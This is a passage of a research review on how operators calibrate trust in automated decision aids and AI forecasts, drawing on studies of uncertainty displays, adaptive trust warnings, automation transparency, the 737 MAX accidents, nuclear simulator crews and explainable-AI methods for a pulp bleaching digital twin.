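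The thesis concludes that showing uncertainty encourages more reflective decisions and reduces the risk of over-reliance. The test provides no direct evidence for this, because the operators made no real decisions and the researchers did not measure whether operators rejected wrong forecasts. The operators also saw the system for the first time that day, and some asked more about AI in general than about the screen.

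### Probabilities or a track record?

Many people struggle with probabilities, so displays like the 42% gauge may mislead operators. An operator might read "90% confidence" as a guarantee, or take 42% to mean the forecast is probably useless even if it beats the recipe. A record of past accuracy seems easier to understand. All four operators in the Holmen test valued seeing one, and most considered it the main basis for trusting the system.

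In a skin cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues, cited by Ljungberg and Kjellberg, accurate confidence figures were not enough by themselves. People adjusted their reliance better when they saw how often the AI had been right. People can also learn how reliable an aid is from its results, without a display of its reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave participants a colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100% or fell from 100 to 50%. Participants depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, although the two groups reported similar trust. Bleaching operators would learn more slowly because they wait hours for each result.

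But numbers can help too. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on an AI more appropriately after the interface began to show how certain it was. Still, the operator who worried about false security had reason to, because a record from months of steady running is weak evidence of how well the twin will predict on the first day with a new wood. Ljungberg and Kjellberg suggest showing only past predictions made under similar conditions, but there may be few of them. If the twin was right in eight of ten similar cases, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97%.

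A mill's twin could show both an interval for the current forecast and a count of how often past intervals contained the result, such as "In the last 50 grade changes, the result fell inside the band 44 times." Operators could use the count to judge how much to trust the interval. This seems the best-supported design, although no study described here has tested the combination with operators who had to act on it.

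### Warnings that appear only when needed

Another weakness of permanent displays is that people stop looking at them. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring reliability information can also increase workload. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, therefore tested warnings that appear only when someone seems to trust automation too much. Their method also covers cases of too little trust, but this experiment did not test them.

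The method compares three probabilities: that the automation will succeed (P_auto), that the person would succeed by hand (P_man), and that the automation will succeed in the person's own estimation (P_trust). A person over-trusts the automation when both of these hold:

P_trust > the person's own estimate of P_man, and P_man > P_auto

The person wrongly expects the automation to do better than they would. Software cannot observe what people expect, so it infers this from their choice of automatic mode.

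In an online simulation, participants flew a drone over a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could inspect a photograph themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% once a thunderstorm began. Participants who inspected by hand during the storm were right about 86% of the time. A reliability indicator stayed on the screen throughout. Four groups also received a warning if they chose the drone during the storm and had chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Each group had a different warning: a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no warnings.

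The indicator alone made little difference. Participants without warnings inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who received the written message inspected 17% in good weather and 63% in the storm. They also became significantly better than the group without warnings at telling damaged roads from sound ones. In the storm, they were right at 72% of checkpoints, compared with 60% for that group, but accuracy did not differ reliably among the five groups.

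These results come from 116 of the 194 participants, because the others flew off course and ran out of time. The experimenters also controlled the weather, so the software always had correct information about when the drone was unreliable. Participants who obeyed the message would have done well without recalibrating their trust. A mill would have to estimate from past results how reliable both the twin and the operator are. If those estimates indicate that a forecast is probably worse than the operator's own judgement, the software could withhold the forecast so that the operator doesn't follow it.

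*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) later tested varying an AI's help according to how much users said they trusted it. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants saw the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The AI gave reasons why its advice might be wrong when trust was high, and reasons supporting its advice when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

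Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from how participants interacted with the AI, instead of asking them. None of their methods accurately identified moments of high or low trust. Operators would therefore have to keep rating their trust in the twin during the shift, which is least practical during an upset.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that continuously compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness, and responds when the gap becomes too large. The researchers logged 144 steps in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. The system was designed to offer explanations when users trusted it too much, but corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where the researchers observed them. Stricter thresholds for riskier tasks did not make it respond as intended. The estimate of trustworthiness also started from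 a general benchmark score rather than evidence about the task, and an observer had to update it by hand. A twin that started from its average accuracy would have the same problem on the first day with a new type of wood.

Operators may also ignore the warnings. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) proposes predicting over-trust one step ahead and warning people before it happens, but leaves open what the system should do if they do not react. Repeating the warning until they respond would add alarms to a control room that may already have too many.

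## Does it help to show operators what the automation is doing?

Licensed nuclear crews worked better when their screens showed what simple, local automation, such as a controller or an interlock, was doing. When software ran whole procedures by itself, extra displays about it brought no clear benefit, and crews noticed fewer problems in the plant. In a series of experiments, similar information made students more willing to accept good advice but, on average, no better at rejecting bad advice.

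### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparency" for two nearly opposite things. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, calls them seeing-into and seeing-through. Operators can see into automation if the screens show what it is responsible for, what its goals are and how it works. They see through it if it is so unobtrusive that they seem to be dealing with the task directly. For example, someone steering a robot remotely wants to focus on the robot's surroundings and forget the software in between.

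Both designs are useful in a bleaching plant. A control loop that holds a pump at its set flow is most useful when the operator can ignore it. When a digital twin recommends a dose, the operator has to judge the recommendation and so must be able to see into the twin. Elsewhere in this report, "transparency" means being able to see into the automation.

Seeing-through works well when the automation almost never needs help. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. Seeing-through becomes dangerous when the automation fails in a way that only a person can correct.

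### The Boeing 737 MAX

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* points out that researchers have rarely examined how crews cope with hidden automation in real operation. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, are an exception. They killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

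Boeing had given the 737 larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply after take-off. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like the older model. If a sensor reading showed too steep an angle during manual flight, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer on the tail. Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots that MCAS was active. In both accidents, the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the aircraft was climbing normally.

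Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. Skraaning and colleagues report that Boeing's engineers had considered an MCAS failure light, but later merged it with the failure light of an existing system. The minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". According to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot took 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a 2012 simulator test. Boeing had designed the system on the assumption that pilots would need four seconds.

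In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain why the pilots could not work out what was happening. If a faulty autopilot moves the stabilizer and pushes the nose down, pulling back on the control column stops the stabilizer motor. MCAS, an automatic system that also moves the stabilizer, disabled this safeguard. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabilizer could not predict whether pulling back would help. The Lion Air captain repeatedly counteracted MCAS with a thumb switch but never mentioned it. After 21 activations he handed the controls to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

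Telling the pilots about MCAS might not have prevented both crashes. The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about it and how to disable it. On the Lion Air flight, a false stall warning and contradictory alerts had confused the pilots before MCAS first acted. Skraaning and colleagues do not reject seeing-through designs, and they speculate that MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors before acting.

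A digital twin that controls pulp bleaching in a closed loop could cause similar confusion. Suppose a dirty sensor makes the twin add too much bleach, and the operator lowers the dose by hand. If the twin raises the dose again without showing this on the screen, the operator may look for a faulty pump.

### The three levels of transparency

Barshi and colleagues cite a finding from the 1980s that pilots who first worked with automated flight controls wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how it had got there and what it would do next. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory in 2014, covers much the same questions in three levels. The levels roughly follow the three parts of situation awareness, and each adds to the one before.

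Here the levels are applied to the bleaching twin's recommendation to use a tenth more chlorine dioxide. The wording and numbers are invented.

| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Goals and actions** | What the twin is trying to do and what it proposes | "Target brightness 88%. Increase the dose by 10%." |
| **2. Reasoning** | Why it proposes this | "The inlet sensor shows darker pulp than an hour ago. Temperature and flow are unchanged." |
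| **3. Projected outcomes** | What the twin expects to happen, and how certain that is | "In two hours: 87 to 89% with the new dose, 85 to 87% with the present one." |

If the inlet sensor is dirty, the second level gives the operator the best chance of catching the error, because it shows the reading behind the advice and the operator may know that nobody has cleaned that sensor for weeks. The first level gives no sign of the error. The third could make the bad advice more convincing, because both forecasts start from the same false reading and look precise. ANDRITZ lists estimated measurements, which it calls virtual transmitters, among the functions of its bleaching twin. A display of the twin's reasoning should distinguish these estimates from real measurements.

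Showing the reasoning is harder when the twin is a neural network. Skraaning and colleagues suggest a compromise they call a translucent box, which gives operators a simplified rationale that is enough to judge the system's actions. They found no established method for designing one. They also ask whether a regulator would accept a control-room technology that its operators cannot understand.

### Three experiments with nuclear crews

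*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments that tested transparency on licensed operating crews. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the displays and results in a review of 17 experiments.

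The first two experiments concerned the automation of individual components through controllers, automatic programs and interlocks, which block unsafe actions such as starting a pump against a closed valve. The transparent interface marked automatic activity next to the component on the process screens. It also had separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave operators spoken and on-screen information about automatic actions.

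Crews with the transparent interface responded faster to both minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations, and rated the work as less complex. They also achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence.

The results for situation awareness, which operators rated themselves on the SART questionnaire, were less consistent. In the first experiment, the interface identified failed equipment but not the cause, and ratings did not change. In the second, ratings were higher when spoken messages gave the cause as well as the failure. This suggests that it is worth telling operators the cause, if their self-ratings are reliable.

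In the third experiment, software controlled the whole plant and carried out the cold start-up procedure. The operators monitored it and intervened if it was interrupted. In one condition, they had to infer what the software was doing from the process measurements. In the other, they had the same measurements plus two displays showing the current part of the sequence, the actions to come, past actions and any alerts.

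The extra displays made no difference to workload, situation awareness, goal achievement or the operators' ratings of their own performance. Operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often than operators who didn't.

This matters because some plans for new plants depend on operators following highly automated processes on screen. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators of future reactors may perform few manual actions. They would have few physical cues to warn them of trouble, and would stay aware of the plant through interface design, data integration and "transparent automation behavior".

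### Why the third experiment differed

One explanation is divided attention. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not easily monitor the process and the software at once, and that the separate displays drew their eyes away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment from this research at the Halden simulator, in which transparency distracted operators from their main tasks.

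The separate displays alone are unlikely to account for the whole difference, because the transparent interface for components also included some, and crews still did better with it. It may matter more that, in the first two experiments, operators could also see automatic activity next to the equipment it affected. If the separate displays did cause the problem, designers could solve it by putting the information on the ordinary process screens.

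Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency helps with automation of individual components, but they warn designers not to assume that it will help with software that acts more like an independent agent. An interlock does one thing for one reason, so a mark beside a valve is enough to show it. Software that starts up a plant takes many actions, and a full account of them can give operators something else to monitor alongside the process.

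The experiments do not show which explanation is right, because the third used different software, different displays, a different operator task and a different measure of situation awareness from the others. A fairer comparison would keep the start-up software and show its actions either on separate displays or beside the pumps and valves they affect.

Whether it helps to show operators what the bleaching twin is doing probably depends on how much the twin does. A recommended dose concerns one pump, so the reason for it can appear beside that pump, much like the information in the first two experiments. A twin that manages a whole grade change, with dozens of set points, would be closer to the third experiment.

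### Mixed results for the three-level model

The nuclear experiments did not use the SAT model, which researchers have tested mainly on military tasks such as directing unmanned vehicles. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed these tests in 2020 and judged it "premature" to accept the model as validated. In 2022, van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the SAT model, and reached a more favourable conclusion about transparency in general.

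| Outcome | Skraaning and colleagues, on tests of the SAT model | Van de Merwe and colleagues, on 17 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | Sometimes improved as predicted, but not consistently from level to level | Often more accurate decisions about proposals; mixed effects on speed |
| **Workload** | Mostly weak or no effects | Increased in two experiments; otherwise fell or did not change |
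| **Trust** | Sometimes clearly higher, sometimes only in parts of the data | Not reviewed |
| **Situation awareness** | Few results, with small effects or none | Improved in some experiments and unchanged in others |

Part of the problem is that experimenters disagreed about what belonged to each level. Skraaning and colleagues found the same kind of information at different levels in different studies, and sometimes at two levels in one display. If one study counts uncertainty as part of the reasoning and another counts it as part of the projected outcome, they are not testing the same second level. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a comparison with a display that had no transparency information.

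The more favourable review is also limited, because 12 of its 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, usually students or local residents. Only four used experts by the review's definition, and in two of those the experts were car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

A later experiment did use professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Greater transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload. But the navigators only had to interpret the information, while a control-room operator would also be running the plant.

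### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A series of Australian experiments with students shows that people can become more accurate without catching more errors. The students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of these experiments, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions and the software was right 75% of the time. With low transparency, the screen showed how much weight the software gave to each factor. With high transparency, it also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores, including the effects of conditions such as rain. High transparency made the students more accurate and faster, and they reported less workload and more trust.

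About half of the students also saw whether the software's confidence in each recommendation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This had no overall effect. When the software's stated confidence was lower, students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. A confidence label on the bleaching twin could have the same result if it made operators more cautious without helping them find the error.

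*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would use the extra information better if they could choose when to see it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants chose high transparency on only 41% of missions. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they considered difficult. Having the choice did not make them more accurate. An operator who must click to see the twin's reasoning may therefore leave it hidden, especially when the advice looks obviously right.

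Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six experiments with this task. On average, high transparency helped students accept right advice but did not significantly improve their rejection of wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the software in general. In the first of the two new experiments, students accepted 88% of the right recommendations with low transparency and 92% with high transparency. The software was right on 80 missions in 100, so that is about three more correct decisions per 100 missions, with no reliable improvement on the 20 where the software was wrong.

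The students could have caught the errors, because the evidence was on the screen. When the software overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph of the software's calculation. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people prefer to spend as little effort as possible and often accept advice without checking it. They also note that the students were still improving at the task when the experiments ended, so experts might use the information differently.

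### Does transparency improve trust or knowledge of the plant?

Transparency could help operators by calibrating their trust in the automation or by improving their knowledge of the plant. If it calibrates trust, operators should accept more of the automation's correct advice and reject more of its wrong advice. If it improves their knowledge of the plant, they should notice deviations sooner, even without advice.

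The nuclear experiments fit the second explanation better. When an interlock closes a valve, the operator can also see from a mark beside the valve why the flow has stopped. Information about simple automation therefore also describes the plant, and the crews who had it detected more deviations. The start-up displays mostly described the software's progress through its procedure, so operators could know which step it had reached and still miss an unusual pressure.

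In the pooled results, students' trust rose but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, so the results are only weak evidence that trust became better calibrated. The higher trust was still partly justified, because the software was usually right and students who had been rejecting good advice gained by following it. Transparency seems to have reduced under-reliance without reducing over-reliance.

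Other experiments found that transparency can also help people reject wrong advice. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite several, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes one from 2023 in which participants were told in advance how reliable the software would be. High transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. People may check the software's reasoning only when they already have cause to doubt its advice. If so, transparency will help least with a very reliable twin, because operators won't expect its rare errors.

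A mill could test the two explanations on a simulator. One group of operators would see the twin's goals and progress, and another would see the measurements behind each recommendation, such as the inlet brightness and the latest laboratory result. Both groups would receive some wrong advice and face some faults that the twin gave no advice about. If the second group caught more of both, knowledge of the plant would be the more likely explanation. If it caught more of the wrong advice but no more of the faults, the measurements would have helped operators judge the twin without making them more aware of the plant.

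## Do explanations of AI predictions help operators judge them?

Explanations have helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones in some experiments, made no difference in others, and in some made wrong advice more persuasive. An explanation here is an account of why the system made a particular prediction, such as a list of the measurements that raised a fault score. In trials in Swedish industry, control-room operators mostly wanted explanations but often misread them. The trials did not test whether explanations led operators to reject more of the wrong forecasts.

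Engineers cannot trace a neural network's forecast to its causes as they can with equations, so developers add a second calculation that estimates how the forecast depends on the inputs. It usually produces either a ranking of the inputs by influence (feature importance) or a change to the inputs that would have led to a different forecast (a counterfactual).

### Feature importance and Shapley values

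Feature importance measures how much each input affected the output. One popular way to calculate it is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among the players who produced it.

Suppose a model monitors a cooled reactor and gives it a fault score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.10 when every reading is normal and 0.80 today, when the cooling flow and the temperature are both abnormal. To divide the rise of 0.70 between the two readings, the software also runs the model with only one of them abnormal at a time. The score is 0.40 with only the flow abnormal and 0.30 with only the temperature abnormal.

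How much a reading adds depends on whether the other one is already abnormal, so the method tries both orders and takes the average.

| Order | Flow adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flow first, then temperature | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Temperature first, then flow | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The method attributes 0.40 of the 0.70 rise to flow and 0.30 to temperature. On its own, the abnormal flow reading would raise the score by 0.30, and the abnormal temperature reading would raise it by 0.20. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are abnormal, and the method splits it equally between them.

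For a model with M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the score when only those inputs have today's values and the rest have normal values. The sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Two inputs require four runs of the model, and each further input doubles that number. 53 inputs would require about nine quadrillion runs, so in practice software estimates the sum.

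Shapley values describe the model and do not prove what happened in the reactor. A contribution of 0.40 means the abnormal flow reading raised the score by 0.40. But the flow may have changed only because a controller opened the valve to cool a reactor that was overheating for some other reason, or the flow meter may be broken.

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, studied faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 53 variables that engineers use as a standard test. In one fault, the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system varied at random. A neural network recognised this fault with 99% accuracy, and SHAP ranked the reactor temperature and the cooling-water valve as the most important inputs. The valve was moving because the control system was compensating for the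 fault. The cause, the temperature of the incoming water, is not among the 53 variables, so it could not appear in any ranking of them.

The ranking pointed to the right part of the plant, as it did for most of the faults, and that could shorten an operator's search. But different methods can disagree about the same network and fault. When the fault was a varying feed composition, SHAP gave most weight to the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients picked out the reactor's cooling water and its valve. What an operator saw as "most important" would therefore have depended on which method an engineer had installed. Gravanis and colleagues judged SHAP more informative here from their knowledge of the process, but they tested neither method on users.

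To find the score for "flow alone", the software combines an abnormal cooling flow with a normal temperature. In a real reactor, the temperature soon rises when the cooling flow drops, so the model's training data may not include this combination, and its score of 0.40 could be little more than a guess. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) warn in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* that changing plant signals one by one produces unrealistic or even infeasible data, but they consider it unclear how far this makes the resulting rankings unreliable.

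### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. Suppose the reactor model raises an alarm when its score reaches 0.50. The score would be 0.30 if the flow were normal and 0.40 if the temperature were normal, so either change would cancel the alarm. Which change is smaller depends on how the designers weigh a degree of temperature against a litre of flow.

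A counterfactual program starts from the forecast an operator wants and finds the change that would produce it. This answers a question much like one operators already ask, which is what they would have to change. The what-if panel of the Holmen prototype worked in the other direction, where operators chose a change and saw the new forecast.

Some of the changes it finds are physically impossible. It may suggest a cooler reactor with the same cooling flow and the same reaction, which would leave some of the heat unaccounted for. For the bleaching tower, it may suggest a larger outflow with the same inflow and a steady level, which would violate the conservation of mass. It may also suggest that the pulp enter with less lignin, when the pulp is already in the tower. Engineers can restrict the search to settings that operators control and states that the plant can reach, but they have to know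 those limits and write them into the program.

Even when an explanation suggests a change that is possible, it mainly describes what would alter the model's prediction. If a faulty thermometer caused the alarm, a lower reading would cancel the alarm without any change in the reactor.

### What 14 operators made of an explained forecast

EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, presented explanations of AI predictions to the people who would use them. Its partners, including ABB, the Swedish pulp producer Södra and the mining company Boliden, built a dashboard for two slow processes: cooking wood chips in a pulp mill's digester until most of the lignin has dissolved, and copper flotation, in which air bubbles lift copper minerals out of ground ore.

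A neural network trained on each plant's records forecast either the Kappa number, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, or the share of copper recovered. The dashboard showed the forecast, a matrix of feature importance, each sensor's readings, and how precise past forecasts had been.

*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which six pulp operators and eight mining operators tried an interface that showed AI forecasts with explanations. They tried it one at a time at their plants and, for safety, in a separate room with no connection to the process. The operators first said aloud what they thought each part of the screen meant, before anyone explained it. The researchers then covered a new forecast with paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Interviews and a short questionnaire followed.

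Covering the forecast tests whether people understand the model, because someone who knows how it uses its inputs should be able to guess its output. Only four operators, two from each industry, used the explanations for this. The others looked at the sensors they normally check and predicted the process itself. (The results for this task give group sizes of seven and six, which do not match the six and eight operators who took part.)

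Brorsson and colleagues point out that in this test, an operator who knows the process well can match an accurate forecast without understanding the model. They recommend including wrong forecasts, so that predicting the model and predicting the process lead to different answers.

The interviews showed several misunderstandings, which Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report in detail:

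- Most operators wrongly thought that the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to get better results. A few thought it could change the process directly, for example by adding chemicals.
- Operators who knew little about AI often took important inputs to be physical causes. Some pulp operators were puzzled that the Kappa number was important for forecasting the Kappa number.
- Some operators took the display of past precision for the range in which the process should stay. Even after an explanation, operators generally did not use it to judge the forecast.
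- The flotation model's inputs included variables such as the day of the month, which operators do not work with and could not make sense of. Sensors that they normally rely on were missing from the screen.

The confusion about the Kappa number is understandable. A slow process changes little from one hour to the next, so the present value is often the best predictor of the next one. A forecasting model will therefore give it a large weight, but an operator can't learn from that weight why the value is drifting. The EXPLAIN Project's 2025 guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, describes this as a general conflict between feature importance, which often relies on correlations, and operators' search for causes.

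The belief that the model controls the process is more dangerous, because an operator who thinks the software is already correcting a deviation may wait for it to finish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators based this belief on their experience with automatic controls, which do adjust doses and valves. Stating on the screen that the model only forecasts would be an easy improvement.

The matrix helped operators in one way, by showing them which sensors to look at first. They then wanted to compare those sensors, as they do in their ordinary trend displays. The dashboard could not show all the sensors at once, so operators had to find a value, remember it and scroll to the next.

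Operators also said they would trust the model if its forecasts were accurate and if they could give feedback and learn what effect it had. Zhang and colleagues add that trust can grow when an explanation names the variables that operators consider essential, even if the model does not rely on them. They treat this as a basis for judging predictions, but it could just as well mislead operators, who would gain confidence without learning anything about the forecast.

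The study measured understanding and collected opinions about trust. It did not measure reliance, because the operators had no decisions to make about a real or simulated process.

### Counterfactuals beside feature importance

The EXPLAIN researchers based their next prototype on how operators already solve problems. They observed and interviewed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a value drifts, the operators plot related variables in one graph and look for something unusual in the past eight hours. If that fails, they search weeks, months or even a year back for a similar situation to see what worked then.

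*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) took its counterfactuals from the plant's history. In the prototype, the ideal Kappa number was 30 and the acceptable range was 27 to 32. If the forecast fell outside this range, the software searched the training data for the five most similar past situations in which the forecast would have stayed within it. Operators could select one and compare its sensor readings with the current ones. Bars beside the graph showed each sensor's weight in the model's forecast for both situations.

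This avoids impossible suggestions, because each of the five situations actually occurred. But they differ from today's situation by more than is needed to alter the forecast. A past situation may differ in 20 ways, only two of which affect the forecast, and the operator has to work out which two.

Five operators from one mill tried the prototype in February 2024. They explored it, answered questions about what it displayed, discussed what might have caused a deviation and how they would respond, and filled in a survey.

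| Question | Answers from five operators |
|---|---|
| Did they understand the counterfactuals? | Four gave 6 out of 7 |
| Did they understand the feature importance? | All five gave 6 out of 7 |
| Which explanation helped them understand the prediction? | Four chose the combination |
| Which helped them find an adjustment to make? | Three chose counterfactuals, one chose both |

The operators' answers suggest that the two explanations are useful for different things, with feature importance showing what the model used and past situations showing what to do, but the evidence is weak. All five operators saw both explanations together and had a facilitator to help them, so the study compares their preferences rather than the effects of using each explanation alone. Some who said they valued the combination mainly used the historical comparison. The prototype also had wrong names for some sensors,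 which the researchers discovered too late to fix, so they told participants to treat the screen as a mock-up.

The operators' main difficulty was judging whether a past situation was like the present one. They wanted to know when it had happened, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening at the time. Two days can have the same temperatures and flows but different wood, so an operator who copies the earlier remedy without knowing that the wood differed may make the pulp worse.

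The guidebook reports that users of a dashboard that detects anomalies in a German power plant also liked seeing past cases. They rated feature importance as the most helpful part, because it could guide a field operator to the location of a fault. They also liked a counterfactual curve of how a signal should have looked, which their existing system did not provide. But users of a later dashboard for copper flotation found historical trends drawn over current data confusing. According to the EXPLAIN Project, operators often do not distinguish the quality of a model from the quality of its explanations, so a bad explanation could make them distrust a good model, and a polished one could make them trust a bad model.

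These are all findings about what operators like and understand, not about whether they notice wrong predictions.

### Why, and why not

In an experiment published in 2023, Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson tested whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones in the maintenance of a hydraulic system. The 24 participants worked with a machine-learning aid that estimated the system's condition. They had no explanation, an explanation of why the aid had given its estimate, or an explanation of both why it had given that estimate and why it had not given another. Gentile summarises this experiment and a later follow-up in *Publications*, an overview of the researcher's own work.

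Suppose the twin of the bleaching plant reports that the chemical pump is worn. A "why" explanation might be that the flow is lower than the pump's setting implies, as it was in earlier cases of wear. A "why not" explanation might add that the twin ruled out a blocked filter because the pressure in front of the pump is normal. An operator who knows that the pressure gauge is stuck would then have a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis.

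Explaining why the aid gave an estimate made participants faster and reduced the workload they reported. When the explanation also covered why the aid did not give a different estimate, participants became better at telling its correct estimates from its incorrect ones. That ability is a measure of correct reliance, or very close to one, and it matters more than a preference in a survey. The results suggest that an explanation can make people quicker and more comfortable without making them better at catching errors.

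The follow-up, published in 2025, had another 24 participants and added counterfactual explanations to the other two kinds. Participants raised fewer false alarms and showed signs of deciding faster and with less effort. Gentile calls the improvements "minor" in the title of his summary and advises caution in interpreting them. Counterfactuals may add little for people who already have the "why" and "why not" explanations.

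In another maintenance experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (2021), showing more of a decision aid's reasoning had no significant effect on participants' estimates of the equipment's state, or on their reliance, trust or workload. Participants had to work out whether the aid's inputs, and the weights it gave them, matched stated best practice. The results may differ between experiments because a list of inputs and weights describes the aid in general, whereas a "why not" explanation addresses the particular mistake it might be making.

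Neither result transfers easily to a control room. Kotriwala and colleagues point out that maintenance engineers plan over long periods and usually have the expertise to check a prediction, while operators often have to respond quickly. During an upset, an operator may not have time to read why the twin ruled out other faults. Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one publication that had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

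In a study of battery faults, operators trusted the model less after seeing mismatches between it and the actual battery. Participants in the maintenance study got better at telling good estimates from bad, whereas this study reported a change in trust. A fall in trust alone doesn't show whether the operators judged the model correctly. They were right to be warier if the mismatches reflected real errors, but if the mismatches didn't matter and the model still diagnosed faults reliably, lower trust could lead them to reject good diagnoses.

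There is even less evidence from factory floors. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) had three experienced press operators respond to four simulated faults, with and without explanations. Apak concludes that trust was better balanced and workload lower with explanations. Apak measured trust with a questionnaire and recorded whether decisions were correct, but the paper gives none of the scores, and three people would be too few to establish a difference anyway.

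### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

The main objection to explanations is that they can persuade people to follow wrong advice. The software explains wrong predictions the same way it explains right ones. If the reactor's fault score of 0.80 is a false alarm, the Shapley values are still 0.40 and 0.30, and they still add up correctly. An operator who takes the correct sum as a sign of quality still doesn't know whether there is a fault.

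van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating XAI*, found such an effect in an experiment on advice for managing diabetes. Some participants saw the rule behind each piece of advice, and others saw examples of similar situations. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither made their decisions better than having no explanation. People who saw the rules did understand the system slightly better, so understanding a system a little better does not guarantee better reliance on it.

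More recent experiments give the objection some support. In the Australian studies that Tatasciore and colleagues pooled in 2025, seeing the software's calculations made students more willing to agree with it but, on average, no better at rejecting wrong advice. The 2026 drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues also measured correct reliance, and participants often gave up right answers when the AI was wrong. But every participant received explanations, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers they would have kept without them.

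Part of the problem may be that explanations add information to control-room screens that already show a lot. Kotriwala and colleagues cite research in which making a model more transparent made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

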